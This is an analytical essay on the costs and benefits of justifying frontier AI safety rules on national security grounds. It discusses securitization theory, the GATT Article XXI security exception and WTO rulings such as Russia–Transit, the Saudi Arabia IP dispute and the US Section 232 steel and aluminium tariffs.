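# Costs and benefits of justifying AI safety rules on national security grounds

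## What it means to base AI safety rules on national security

Governments have begun to regulate frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A rule may require a developer to test a model before release, report how it trained the model, protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy) from theft, or keep the model from certain foreign customers. A government can base such a rule on consumer protection, its general power to regulate markets, or national security, meaning the protection of the state against hostile powers, attack or war. The European Union and California have based AI safety laws on grounds other than security, while the US federal government has repeatedly used security powers. The choice affects how fast officials can act, who can oversee them, how much the public learns,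 and how other countries respond.

The phrase "national security grounds" covers three separate things, which do not have to match. The domestic power is the statute under which an official issues the order, such as a defence production act, an export control act or an emergency powers act. The treaty defence is the argument the government would make if another state complained that the rule broke an agreement between them. The public reason is what ministers tell voters, companies and allies. Government lawyers pick the domestic power, politicians give the public reason when the rule is announced, and trade diplomats may have to find a treaty defence years later.

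President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 rested on a wartime statute but read mostly like ordinary regulation. It required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, using powers from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry in wartime. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded the vocabulary of twenty-five texts on AI from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In Biden's order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the shares were 3.34% and 10.67%, and China appeared 696 times. Word counts are a crude measure, though, and one would expect a security commission to discuss adversaries.

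### One testing duty on three grounds

Suppose a government wants every developer of a frontier model to test it before release and report the results to an official body. The government could write this requirement in at least three ways.

| | Product safety | Commerce | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic power | A statute on dangerous products, as for medicines | A statute on fair trading or a common market | A defence, export or emergency statute, often already in force |
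| Who checks the results | A civilian safety regulator | A trade or competition authority | A defence or intelligence body, or a civilian office that works with one |
| What the test looks for | Harm to users and bystanders | False claims and hidden defects | Help for hostile states or terrorists, for example with cyberattacks |
| What the public sees | The standard, and usually the outcome | The developer's disclosures | Possibly only that a test took place |
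| Defence if another state complains | The general exceptions, for aims such as human health | Equal treatment of foreign and domestic sellers | The security exception |

These differences are tendencies, since a security statute can include a duty to publish and product regulators keep many trade secrets confidential. But the differences compound. A developer that fails a product safety test can usually read the standard and challenge it in court as unreasonable, while one that fails a security test may never learn what the testers were looking for. Foreign developers may also face stricter security tests than domestic ones, because the worry is partly about who controls the model.

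A government can impose the testing duty without citing national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that reporting duties of this kind are standard in the drug and aviation industries, where nobody regards them as emergency measures. But they argue that a system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every model above some capability would probably require a prior claim that AI threatens security. Governments can therefore choose whether to justify the milder rules, which make up most of what they have tried, on security grounds, and it is fair to ask what they gain by doing so.

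### Securitization

"Securitization" is political scientists' term for moving an issue out of ordinary politics and into the realm of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main book of the Copenhagen School. They described it as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game."

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) defines securitization in several parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone in authority, declares that a referent object faces a threat to its existence. The referent object is whatever needs protecting, most often the state, though it can be an economy, a culture or the climate. The actor then claims the right to emergency measures that normal rules would forbid. This remains a "securitizing move" until a relevant audience, which may be the public or a circle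 of political and military elites, accepts it. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) lists three corresponding steps in successful securitization: someone identifies an existential threat, emergency action follows, and breaking free of the rules changes relations with others. The actor typically argues that unless this problem is dealt with first, no other problem will matter.

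Securitization theory treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. Wæver argues in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that a state official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Because the state and its elites define that right, he argues, they can easily use it for their own ends.

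A claim of threat can succeed without being true, since success shows only, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put it, that the portrayal persuaded people. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road traffic, which kills many more people each year than terrorism does. Governments accept traffic deaths as a fact of life but have suspended civil rights over terrorism. Conversely, a model that really could help someone build a pathogen might fail to alarm anyone who matters. A well-founded warning that succeeds is still securitization. Taureck insists that the theory traces what talk of security does and doesn't judge whether the talk is justified. Wæver would rather see issues return to ordinary politics, and regards security as a failure to deal with them there. Some of his critics reply that climate change is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment, and people who fear catastrophe from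 AI could say the same.

An AI rule based on a security statute is not securitization in this sense if officials apply it through routine procedures that everyone already accepts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish talk of threats, which names an adversary and justifies secrecy and exceptional powers, from talk of risks, which concerns diffuse future harm and leads to safety margins and long-term management. They prefer the language of risk because it leaves more room for international agreement, but concede that it can make insecurity feel permanent.

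### The text of Article XXI

If another state objects to a rule, the wording of a treaty matters more than a persuasive speech. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), concluded in 1947, governs trade in goods among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its security exception, Article XXI, lets a member break trade rules to protect its essential security interests. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the text of the article.

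- The opening words, "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", set the article above every other duty in the GATT.
- Paragraph (a) deals with information. A member may withhold anything whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.
- Paragraph (b) deals with action. A member may do what "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls under one of three heads: (i) it relates to fissionable materials or their raw materials; (ii) it relates to trade in weapons and ammunition, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment; or (iii) the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".
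- Paragraph (c) lets members carry out their duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security.

Most of the legal argument is about the words "it considers" in paragraph (b), which appear before "necessary" but not in the three numbered items that follow. If the words apply to the whole paragraph, the exception is self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides alone whether it applies and no tribunal can review the decision. If they apply only to "necessary", a tribunal can at least review whether there is a war or an emergency. The United States holds that tribunals cannot review such claims, and it made this a sticking point in talks on WTO reform, according to Akin Gump's *The conundrum of the essential security exception*, a law firm analysis. In 2019, the first WTO panel to rule on the question rejected the fully self-judging reading.

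Paragraph (a) gets less attention but is directly relevant to AI. It lets a government that orders a test because of secret intelligence withhold that intelligence from the WTO, though doing so may leave the government with little evidence to prove its case.

Two later agreements contain counterparts to the GATT article. Article 73 of TRIPS, the agreement on intellectual property, repeats the GATT text almost word for word. Article XIV *bis* of GATS, the agreement on services, replaces the category for weapons with one for services that provision a military establishment, and adds fusionable materials to fissionable ones. Unlike the GATT article, it also requires members to inform the Council for Trade in Services, as fully as possible, of action they take under paragraphs (b) and (c) and of when it ends. None of the three texts mentions computing. Which text applies would depend on what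 the AI safety rule covers, since chips are goods, while paid access to a model over the internet looks more like a service.

### How a WTO dispute runs

The WTO's *A unique contribution* describes WTO disputes as "essentially about broken promises". A member that thinks another has broken the rules agrees to use the common procedure instead of retaliating on its own. It first requests consultations. If these don't settle the matter within 60 days, it may ask for a panel, a small group of adjudicators who hear that one case. Other members with an interest can take part as third parties. According to Beijing Review's *WTO Dispute Settlement Process* (2013), the panel should report to the parties within six months of its composition, or three if the case is urgent, and the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, adopts the report between 20 and 60 days after it circulates. The losing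 side can't block adoption alone, because that takes a consensus against the report. Either party may appeal before the report is adopted.

WTO members still use this dispute process. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026, members considered Brazil's request for a panel on extra US duties. The process is slower than its timetable suggests. In the dispute that led to the first ruling on Article XXI, Ukraine requested consultations in September 2016, and the panel report is dated April 2019.

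The appeal stage of WTO disputes has broken down because the United States refuses to let members fill the seats on the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 23 June 2026 the United States blocked a request from 130 members for the 98th time, and Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* records that the count has since reached 100. The EU's position, in the EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), is that the WTO has not guaranteed binding two-stage review since 11 December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a body with no members and leave the ruling without binding force. The United States lodged such an appeal in February 2026 over tax credits, which Kanth (2026) called contradictory in *In a twist, US appeals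 to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025) describes a substitute that some members have agreed on, but it binds only those who join. For a large state outside that arrangement, the practical consequences of a weak treaty defence are now mostly diplomatic, namely lost goodwill and a precedent that others can use.

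### What governments hope for and what critics fear

The most obvious advantage of basing AI safety rules on national security is speed. Security statutes are often broad and already in force, so a president or minister can act without waiting for a legislature. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for instance, exempts export rules from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Even where courts can hear a challenge, governments expect deference, because judges are reluctant to overrule the executive on whether a foreign threat exists. Security agencies also have secret information about what hostile states and criminal groups are trying to do, which a product regulator would not normally see.

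The remaining attraction is political. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* suggests that safety advocates use security language because Republicans have little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might be much more willing to make a strategic one safe and reliable. This is a plausible conjecture about motives. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add a more principled argument. Countries gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons, and only afterwards negotiated a convention against such weapons. A government that makes AI developers block help with bioweapons, or protect model weights from foreign spies, likewise makes other countries safer, whether or not it intends to.

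Leicht mostly worries about the drawbacks. Once capabilities are secret, officials can dismiss outside experts' objections by saying the experts do not know enough, and can make decisions about risk out of public view. He also calls the shift to national security irreversible, because contracts, budgets and privileged information build up around it. That is probably too strong, since issues sometimes return to ordinary politics, but the interests he lists would slow the return. Secrecy also allows military capture, in which defence or intelligence bodies shape a safety rule to serve their own aims. For example, an agency that wants to use a capability itself has a reason to define the danger as others having it.

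Foreign governments cannot easily tell a safety measure from a bid for advantage. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which a step that one state takes to protect itself alarms the others, they respond in kind, and everyone ends up less safe. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, which gave foreign readers some reason to doubt that American AI rules were only about safety. Basing the rules on national security may also narrow the meaning of safety. A model can pass a test of whether it would help enemies and still give dangerous medical advice or discriminate between job applicants.

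The benefits and the costs often have the same source. Officials gain speed by skipping the steps at which outsiders might catch a mistake, and they get secret intelligence on condition that they keep it secret. Whether the benefits outweigh the costs depends on the rule and on who administers it, so each case has to be judged separately, using the same five questions.

1. **How fast could the government act?** The measure is the time from the decision to a binding rule, and whether officials needed new legislation.
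2. **Who could review it?** This covers courts, legislatures and WTO panels, and whether any of them had the power to change the outcome.
3. **What did the government publish?** The rule itself, the thresholds, the test methods, the results and the evidence of danger can each be public or secret.
4. **Who defined the danger?** A list of harms from a legislature or a civilian laboratory may differ from one drawn up by an intelligence agency, and military capture or a narrowed idea of safety would appear here first.
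5. **How did other states react?** They may copy the rule, cooperate with it, complain, retaliate, or start a programme of their own.

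## Russia–Transit: the first WTO ruling on the security exception

Ukraine's complaint about Russia's limits on goods crossing Russian territory led a WTO panel to interpret Article XXI, the security exception, for the first time. The panel had to decide whether a state that invokes national security escapes review altogether. A government defending an AI safety rule before a WTO panel would probably have to satisfy the interpretation in that panel's report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019).

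### Russia's restrictions and Ukraine's complaint

Ukraine's government changed in February 2014, and the new one chose closer ties with the European Union over an economic union with Russia. Russia annexed Crimea, fighting began in eastern Ukraine, and the United States, the EU and others imposed sanctions on Russia. On 6 August 2014 Russia's president authorised bans on food from those countries, and the government imposed the bans the next day. In November it restricted the transit of those foods through Belarus to stop traders from evading the bans.

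Russia widened its restrictions in 2016. On 1 January, the day a free trade area between Ukraine and the EU took provisional effect, it closed its border with Ukraine to road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan. Lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus and carry seals and registration cards for inspection at fixed control points. On 1 July Russia extended the detour to freight for the Kyrgyz Republic. It also banned all transit to either country of goods that were covered by the food bans or subject to import duty in the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of Russia and four other former Soviet states. The Kazakh and Kyrgyz governments could ask for exemptions, but according to Ukraine, Russia had granted none.

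Russia needed no new legislation for the 2016 measures. A 2006 law lets the president impose economic sanctions, on proposals from the Russian Security Council, when a foreign state's unfriendly act threatens Russia's interests and security. The president and his security advisers therefore decided both what the threat was and how to respond to it.

In a complaint begun in 2016, Ukraine argued that Russia's restrictions violated GATT Article V, which guarantees freedom of transit. It also argued that Russia had breached its duties to publish trade rules and the commitments it made when joining the WTO. The WTO's director-general appointed three panellists in June 2017, chaired by Georges Abi-Saab, a former member of the Appellate Body. The WTO circulated the panel's report to members on 5 April 2019, 22 months after the appointments, compared with a nominal time limit of six months.

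Russia told the panel that an emergency had arisen in 2014, that Russia alone could judge the emergency and the response, and that the panel should note its invocation of Article XXI(b)(iii) and go no further (paragraphs 7.27 to 7.30). It did not try to show that its restrictions complied with Article V.

The United States, one of seventeen third parties, agreed with Russia that the panel should make no findings. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction in the limited sense that WTO members had set it up, but called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers essential to its security (7.51 and 7.52). The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) argued in its *U.S. Third Party Oral Statement* (2018) that Article XXI is "self-judging by the Member taking action". Dreyer (2019) reports in *WTO report on Russia-Ukraine transit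 and national security disputes to test future* that no other WTO member supported Russia. The United States had an interest in the argument because it would soon use it to defend its own tariffs on steel and aluminium.

Other third parties wanted wide latitude for states but not immunity. Australia, for example, thought a panel should accept a state's view of what was necessary if the state sincerely held it, but should look for a "sufficient nexus" between the action and the security interest (7.36).

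### Why the panel could review the claim

The panel started from the principle that an international tribunal can determine the limits of its own jurisdiction (7.53). The WTO's dispute rules list special procedures for certain agreements, and none concerns Article XXI (7.54 to 7.56). Russia's objection therefore depended on the meaning of the words "which it considers".

These words could apply only to "necessary", to "essential security interests" as well, or even to the numbered heads, which would make the exception fully self-judging (7.63). The panel conceded that the grammar allowed the widest reading. It rejected that reading because the heads limit a state's discretion, and they would have no use if the state alone decided whether it had met them (7.65). An outsider can also establish whether a war is under way and whether a measure began during it (7.70 and 7.71). The panel added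 that the trading system would offer little predictability if a member's obligations depended on its own will (7.79).

The drafting history supported the same conclusion, which was awkward for the United States, since it had proposed the clause. The panel used a historian's work in the US archives to recount how the American delegation had argued over the text in July 1947 (7.89 to 7.91). The War Department's representative wanted each state to interpret the exception for itself. Others feared abuse, and one delegate would rather have abandoned the charter than included such an exception. Those who wanted limits won the delegation's vote. Later that month, a US delegate told the other negotiators that the exception must not be broad enough to cover "measures which really have a commercial purpose" (7.93). When Australia asked whether the normal dispute procedures would still apply, the same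 delegate said they would, but added that nobody could claim that a state acting under the article was violating the charter (7.94). Supporters of a self-judging exception can fairly cite that remark, but it does not settle who decides whether a state was acting under the article.

The panel concluded that invoking Article XXI does not shield "a challenged measure from all scrutiny" (7.100). It rejected both the Russian and the American arguments (7.103).

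### The review standard

The panel had more power to review the invocation under some parts of the clause than others. It left some decisions to the state, subject to a duty of good faith, and one entirely to the state.

| Element of Article XXI(b)(iii) | Who decides | What the panel checks | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or other emergency in international relations | The panel | Whether one exists, as a matter of fact | 7.71 to 7.77 |
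| "Taken in time of" | The panel | Whether the state acted during the emergency | 7.70 |
| Essential security interests | The state, in good faith | Whether the state has described them well enough to be believed | 7.130 to 7.135 |
| Connection between measure and interests | The state, in good faith | Whether the connection is at least plausible | 7.138 and 7.139 |
| Necessity | The state | Nothing | 7.146 and 7.147 |

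The panel defined an emergency in international relations as open or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state (7.76). Political and economic disputes do not qualify, however urgent they seem, unless they give rise to interests in defence, military matters, or maintaining law and public order (7.75). The panel inferred this from the neighbouring provisions, which concern nuclear materials, arms and military supplies.

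The panel read "essential security interests" as a narrower term than "security interests", covering those related to a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home (7.130). Each state may generally decide what those functions require in its own situation, but it must do so in good faith. It can't simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest to get out of a bargain it has made (7.133).

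Good faith also requires a state to describe its interests "sufficiently enough to demonstrate their veracity" (7.134). The further the emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the less obvious those interests are, and the more specifically the state must describe them (7.135).

Finally, the measure must have some plausible relation to those interests. The panel asked whether Russia's restrictions were "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect itself (7.139). This test is much easier to meet than the general exceptions of Article XX. A state that relies on the exception for human health, for instance, may have to show that no reasonable alternative would have restricted trade less. The panel does not ask about alternatives under Article XXI(b)(iii), because the words "which it considers" let the state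 decide whether its measure is necessary (7.108 and 7.146).

### Why Russia won

Losing on jurisdiction did Russia little harm, because it could pass this test with almost no argument. The UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014, and by December 2016 it had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. Several countries had imposed sanctions. The panel concluded from this that an emergency had begun in 2014, and it declined to say who was responsible (7.121 to 7.123). Russia had introduced all the restrictions after the emergency began.

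Russia never spelled out its essential security interests, but it had referred to the security of its border with Ukraine. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was so close to the "hard core" of war (7.136 and 7.137).

Ukraine's best argument was that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU, and the timing supported this. The panel accepted that Russia had reacted directly to the agreement, but considered this only part of the explanation. Ukraine's turn towards the EU was tied to the change of government, the breakdown in relations and the sanctions, so a response to the agreement could also be a response to the emergency (7.141 and 7.142). The restrictions also applied to traffic from Ukraine, particularly across the troubled border. The panel found it plausible that the restrictions were connected to the emergency, which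 left Russia to judge whether they were necessary.

Without the exception, Russia would probably have lost. The panel said that in normal times Ukraine would have made out a case that all three sets of restrictions broke the guarantee of free transit (8.2). Ukraine did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019 (Interfax-Ukraine, *WTO confirms decision of arbitrators on transit dispute between Ukraine and Russia*, 2019).

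### Saudi Arabia: one measure passes, another fails

The next panel to apply the standard dealt with a crisis that involved no fighting. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, closed the border and barred Qatari citizens, saying it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism. Qatar denied supporting either. Two months later a pirate operation called beoutQ began showing the broadcasts of beIN, a Qatari company that held Middle Eastern rights to much of the world's top sport. According to Egypt Independent, Qatar filed its complaint in 2018. It objected, among other things, that beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to defend its rights and that the Saudi authorities would not prosecute beoutQ.

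In *Saudi Arabia* (2020), a dispute under the matching security exception in TRIPS, the WTO panel adopted the reasoning from *Russia–Transit* (2019) and set it out as four questions: whether an emergency existed, whether the state acted during it, whether the state had described its security interests well enough for the panel to compare them with the measure, and whether the measure was plausibly connected to those interests (paragraph 7.242 of the 2020 report).

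Saudi Arabia passed the first three steps. The panel found evidence of a grave crisis in the complete severance of relations and in repeated accusations by several states that Qatar supported terrorism (7.257 to 7.263). Qatar and Japan had objected that relying on the severance was circular, since a state could create an emergency by breaking off relations and then use that emergency to excuse its actions. The panel avoided the issue by observing that Qatar was challenging other acts, not the break itself (7.264 and 7.265), so a future panel may have to decide it.

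The panel reached different results on the two measures at the fourth step. Saudi Arabia had warned its citizens against expressing sympathy for Qatar, and this warning and related measures kept Saudi lawyers from representing beIN. The panel found that these measures were plausibly connected to security because they fitted a general policy of ending all contact with Qataris. Saudi media had announced the warning the day after the break in relations (7.286 to 7.288).

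The panel found no rational connection between that policy and the failure to prosecute beoutQ, and rejected the defence for this measure (7.289 to 7.293). Saudi prosecutors could have charged a pirate without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries, and UEFA, the Premier League and BBC Studios had sent evidence to the Saudi authorities or to the satellite operator that carried the channels. Brazil told the panel that it could not see how letting a pirate operate would benefit any country's essential security.

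The panel report on Saudi Arabia's intellectual property measures never took formal effect. Saudi Arabia appealed it on 28 July 2020. Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry complained in its *Statement by the Ministry of Commerce and Industry* that Saudi Arabia had first declared itself "fully vindicated". The Appellate Body had too few members to hear the case, so the appeal blocked adoption of the report, as antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020) records. Qatar proposed arbitration instead, in a letter quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (2020).

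Qatar and Saudi Arabia settled the dispute through diplomacy. Voice of the Cape's *Qatar, Saudi Arabia withdraw WTO legal disputes amid regional reconciliation* traces the settlement to an agreement that Gulf leaders signed at Al-Ula in January 2021. In April 2022 Saudi Arabia withdrew its appeal, and Qatar agreed to end the case without seeking adoption of the report, according to the WTO's *Dispute settlement* (2023). Later panels can still use the report's reasoning, but its finding that a measure failed the plausibility test, the only such finding so far, is not binding.

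### Too intrusive or too deferential?

The United States attacked the 2019 ruling on the day it was adopted, calling it "seriously flawed" and "unpersuasive" (Bloomberg Law, *U.S. Calls WTO National Security Ruling ‘Seriously Flawed’*, 2019). Washington held that security is a political judgement which trade adjudicators have neither the authority nor the means to second-guess. Russia had similarly warned that such disputes could endanger the trading system. The panel answered that a tribunal may decide a legal question even when the surrounding dispute is political, as the International Court of Justice has repeatedly held. In practice, the panel also intruded little. It decided whether an emergency existed and when the measures began, and gave Russia the benefit of the doubt on nearly everything else.

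A narrower American complaint, that the panel had built a defence Russia never made, has more force. Ukraine, from the opposite side, had also argued that Russia had not met its burden of proof (7.113). The Saudi panel was generous in the same way. Saudi Arabia said that, with one possible exception, it was not claiming that the specific acts Qatar challenged were necessary for its security. The panel still read the Saudi defence as covering the whole dispute (7.275 to 7.278 of the 2020 report).

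Other critics think the 2019 panel was too lenient with Russia. In *Separating the political from the economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) examined the economics of the transit restrictions and concluded that the panel should have assessed them more strictly. They regard its reasoning on plausibility as circular. The panel had counted Ukraine's turn to the EU among the causes of the emergency, so retaliation against an EU trade agreement could pass as protection from the emergency. A government with a commercial motive and a real conflict nearby could exploit this reasoning.

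In the legal half of the same paper, however, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen find that the ruling fits the design of Article XXI(b), and they credit it with giving later panels a way to review abuses. Ukraine had wanted the panel to ask whether Russia could reasonably have concluded that its measures were necessary (7.34), but that comes close to reviewing necessity, which the text leaves to the state. The Saudi case also shows that a measure can fail the plausibility test, though only if it has no visible link to the crisis.

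It is less certain how far the standard will govern later disputes. WTO panel reports bind only the parties, and WITA's *The WTO Panel Report on Article XXI*, a commentary from a Washington trade association, argues that other panels need not follow this one. The Saudi panel did follow it, but Saudi Arabia and Qatar had both accepted its general approach (paragraph 7.243 of the 2020 report), so neither pressed the panel to reconsider it.

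### How much a state must disclose

Russia disclosed very little. Its first written submission said only that an emergency in 2014 had threatened its essential security interests, and Ukraine complained of being "left in the dark". At the second hearing, in May 2018, Russia asked whether it would be an emergency if there was unrest in a neighbouring country close to the border, that country had lost control of its frontier, refugees were crossing, and other states had imposed sanctions without UN authority. Russia called the question hypothetical. When the panel asked how closely it matched reality, Russia's representative said that the hypothetical form let Russia avoid giving information it could not disclose. The representative then pointed to a report that Ukraine had submitted to the WTO in 2016, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east (7.114 and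 7.115).

The panel accepted Russia's description of the emergency as sufficient. Russia had indicated when the emergency arose and that it involved Ukraine, affected the border and had led to sanctions, and the situation was public knowledge (7.119). Russia also argued that it could not be made to explain more because of Article XXI(a), the paragraph on withholding information. Ukraine replied that a state could not use that paragraph to escape its burden of proof. The panel did not have to settle the point because it was satisfied with what Russia had said.

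The 2019 ruling's principle that a less warlike emergency needs a more specific explanation has so far had little effect. In a later dispute with Saudi Arabia, Qatar argued that the crisis was far from war and that the principle therefore called for a precise account of the interests at stake. The panel saw no basis for demanding more than Saudi Arabia's reference to "the dangers of terrorism and extremism". It described the requirement to state those interests as "not a particularly onerous one", because its main purpose is to give the panel something to compare the measure with (paragraphs 7.280 and 7.281 of the 2020 report).

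Staying silent about how the measure related to the security interest was riskier. The EU asked Saudi Arabia for a plausible explanation of why its security required the continued infringement of European companies' rights. Saudi Arabia had chosen not to address the facts Qatar presented, and the panel looked for a connection itself and found none.

A state can therefore satisfy a panel without disclosing intelligence if it points to a publicly known emergency, names the interest it is protecting, and explains how the measure protects that interest where this is not obvious. Neither ruling settles what happens when the evidence of the emergency is secret, as it might be for an AI rule based on classified tests.

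## The Section 232 steel and aluminium tariffs

The United States invoked the security exception to defend its duties on foreign steel and aluminium, many of which fell on allies. Russia could point to a war in a neighbouring country when it used the same clause, but the United States had nothing comparable. WTO panels ruled against the United States in 2022, but it has neither accepted the rulings nor removed the duties.

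### How Section 232 works

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department first investigates, consulting the Defense Department, and has 270 days to report. If the secretary of commerce finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do, and another 15 days to act. Congress does not have to approve the president's action.

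Section 232 defines security broadly. It requires the president and the commerce secretary to recognise that the nation's security depends on its economic welfare, and to weigh the effects of foreign competition on individual industries, including lost jobs, skills and investment. Imports can therefore threaten national security by putting a factory out of business, even if they come from a friendly country.

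In January 2018 the secretary of commerce reported that steel and aluminium imports were "weakening our internal economy" and so threatened national security. Raja (2022), in *Trade*, sets out the secretary's argument on steel. The armed forces and critical infrastructure need steel, and domestic production depends on a healthy industry. Imports were closing mills, cutting jobs and reducing profits, which left less capacity for a national emergency. Global overcapacity, led by China, would make this worse. The secretary recommended duties or quotas that would let American mills run at about 80% of capacity, a target set for the industry's commercial health rather than for military supply.

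*The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling* (Alexander, 2023) cites a Defense Department memo that put military demand for each metal at only about 3% of US production. Alexander takes the memo to mean that national security did not require the tariffs, but Defense Secretary James Mattis's position was more mixed. He agreed that unfairly traded imports could impair security. However, he did not think they stopped his department from getting the metal it needed, and he worried about the tariffs' effect on allies. This was almost the opposite of military capture, since a trade department used a military reason to justify a policy that the military was lukewarm about.

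### The 2018 duties

On 8 March 2018 President Trump imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, less than eleven months after Commerce had opened its investigations. He exempted Canada and Mexico, later withdrew the exemptions, and then restored them, which Alexander attributes to his wanting their support for a new North American trade agreement. The United States also exempted Australia, set quotas for Argentina, Brazil and South Korea, and for a time doubled the duty on Turkish steel to 50%.

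These differences made the security claim harder to believe. A government could reasonably exempt allies because their metal would still arrive in wartime, but Norway, a NATO member, paid the full duty.

China, the European Union, India, Norway, Russia, Switzerland, Turkey, Canada and Mexico all complained to the WTO. Several of them put duties on about $23 billion of American goods without waiting for a ruling. They argued that the American duties were really safeguards, the temporary barriers that WTO rules allow against a surge of imports. Exporters hurt by a safeguard may sometimes respond in kind without first winning a case. Maruyama and Wolff (2023), in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, regard the EU's use of this argument as a weak legal pretext for retaliation it would have carried out anyway.

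### The panel rulings of December 2022

On 9 December 2022 the same three panellists ruled against the United States in four cases, brought by China (DS544), Norway (DS552), Switzerland (DS556) and Turkey (DS564). They found that the duties exceeded the ceilings the United States had promised in earlier negotiations, and that the exemptions favoured some members over others. In the three cases that raised the point, they also found that the quotas broke the general ban on import quotas. The outcome therefore depended on whether Article XXI excused these violations.

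The United States again argued that the exception was self-judging. It based this on grammar, arguing in USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* that the words "taken in time of" describe the state's action and so fall under the state's own judgement. The panels disagreed (paragraph 7.128 of the China report).

American lawyers were slow to say what the emergency was. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), a blog post that traces their pleadings, finds that they said nothing about the circumstances behind the duties at the first hearing, in October 2019. In September 2020 they defined an emergency as an unexpected situation of danger or conflict in political or economic dealings between nations that needs urgent attention. They first argued at the close of the second hearing, in January 2021, that the worst excess capacity in the industry's history had brought American steelmaking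 to a point where the damage might be hard to reverse.

The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in its gravity or severity, and that a purely domestic problem cannot qualify. Two of the three factors in the Commerce reports, the displacement of American metal by imports and the harm to American producers, were domestic. The third, global excess capacity, was international. But the American evidence for it included statements from G7 and OECD meetings in which governments called the problem serious and agreed to work on it together. The panels saw this as a shared concern, but not as tensions "of a critical or serious nature" between states (7.147 and 7.148).

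This reading is stricter than the one in *Russia–Transit*, at least in emphasis. The 2019 panel accepted "heightened tension or crisis" as an emergency and allowed that an economic dispute could qualify if it created defence or military interests. The United States might have met that standard by arguing that a country without steel mills cannot fight a long war. The 2022 panels instead asked how badly the situation had disrupted relations between states. Because they found no emergency, they did not decide whether the duties were plausibly connected to security, a point on which the American case was stronger.

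The Commerce Department's public reports hurt the American defence. The department had written them to satisfy a domestic statute that equates security with economic health, so it did not try to identify an international emergency (7.143). Russia had disclosed almost nothing, but it won because everyone already knew about its emergency.

*The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* criticises the panels for treating diplomacy as evidence that there was no emergency. A government can negotiate while also acting alone, and counting negotiation against a government gives it a reason not to negotiate. The post also suggests that the United States might have won with a clearer and earlier argument, and the WTO panel in China's case did limit its conclusion to the "evidence and arguments submitted". Another post on the same blog, *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section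 232* (2022), asks what would have happened if the United States had named a different emergency. Rivalry with China is the obvious candidate, but it would hardly explain the duties on metal from Norway and Switzerland.

### The Hong Kong marking rule

On 21 December 2022, twelve days after the steel rulings, another panel rejected an American security claim, this one unrelated to protecting industry. China had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and the authorities had arrested leading democracy activists. The United States responded, among other measures, by requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled as coming from China. Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, filed a complaint there.

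The panel found that the marking rule broke WTO law and that Article XXI(b)(iii) did not excuse it. The situation was serious, but relations between the United States and Hong Kong had not broken down or come close to it, and the two still traded and cooperated in many areas. The crisis was not grave enough for the exception to apply, even if the political motive was sincere.

Maruyama and Wolff call the combined effect of these rulings bizarre, because Russia won the right to block Ukraine's trade after seizing its territory, while the United States lost a case about a labelling requirement. They add that a more aggressive American response, such as declaring that a state of hostilities existed with China, might have met the test. A government is unlikely to escalate a conflict to win a trade case, but they are right that the test measures how bad a crisis is, regardless of who caused it,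 so a state that acts early and mildly has a weaker defence.

### Appeals to a body with no members

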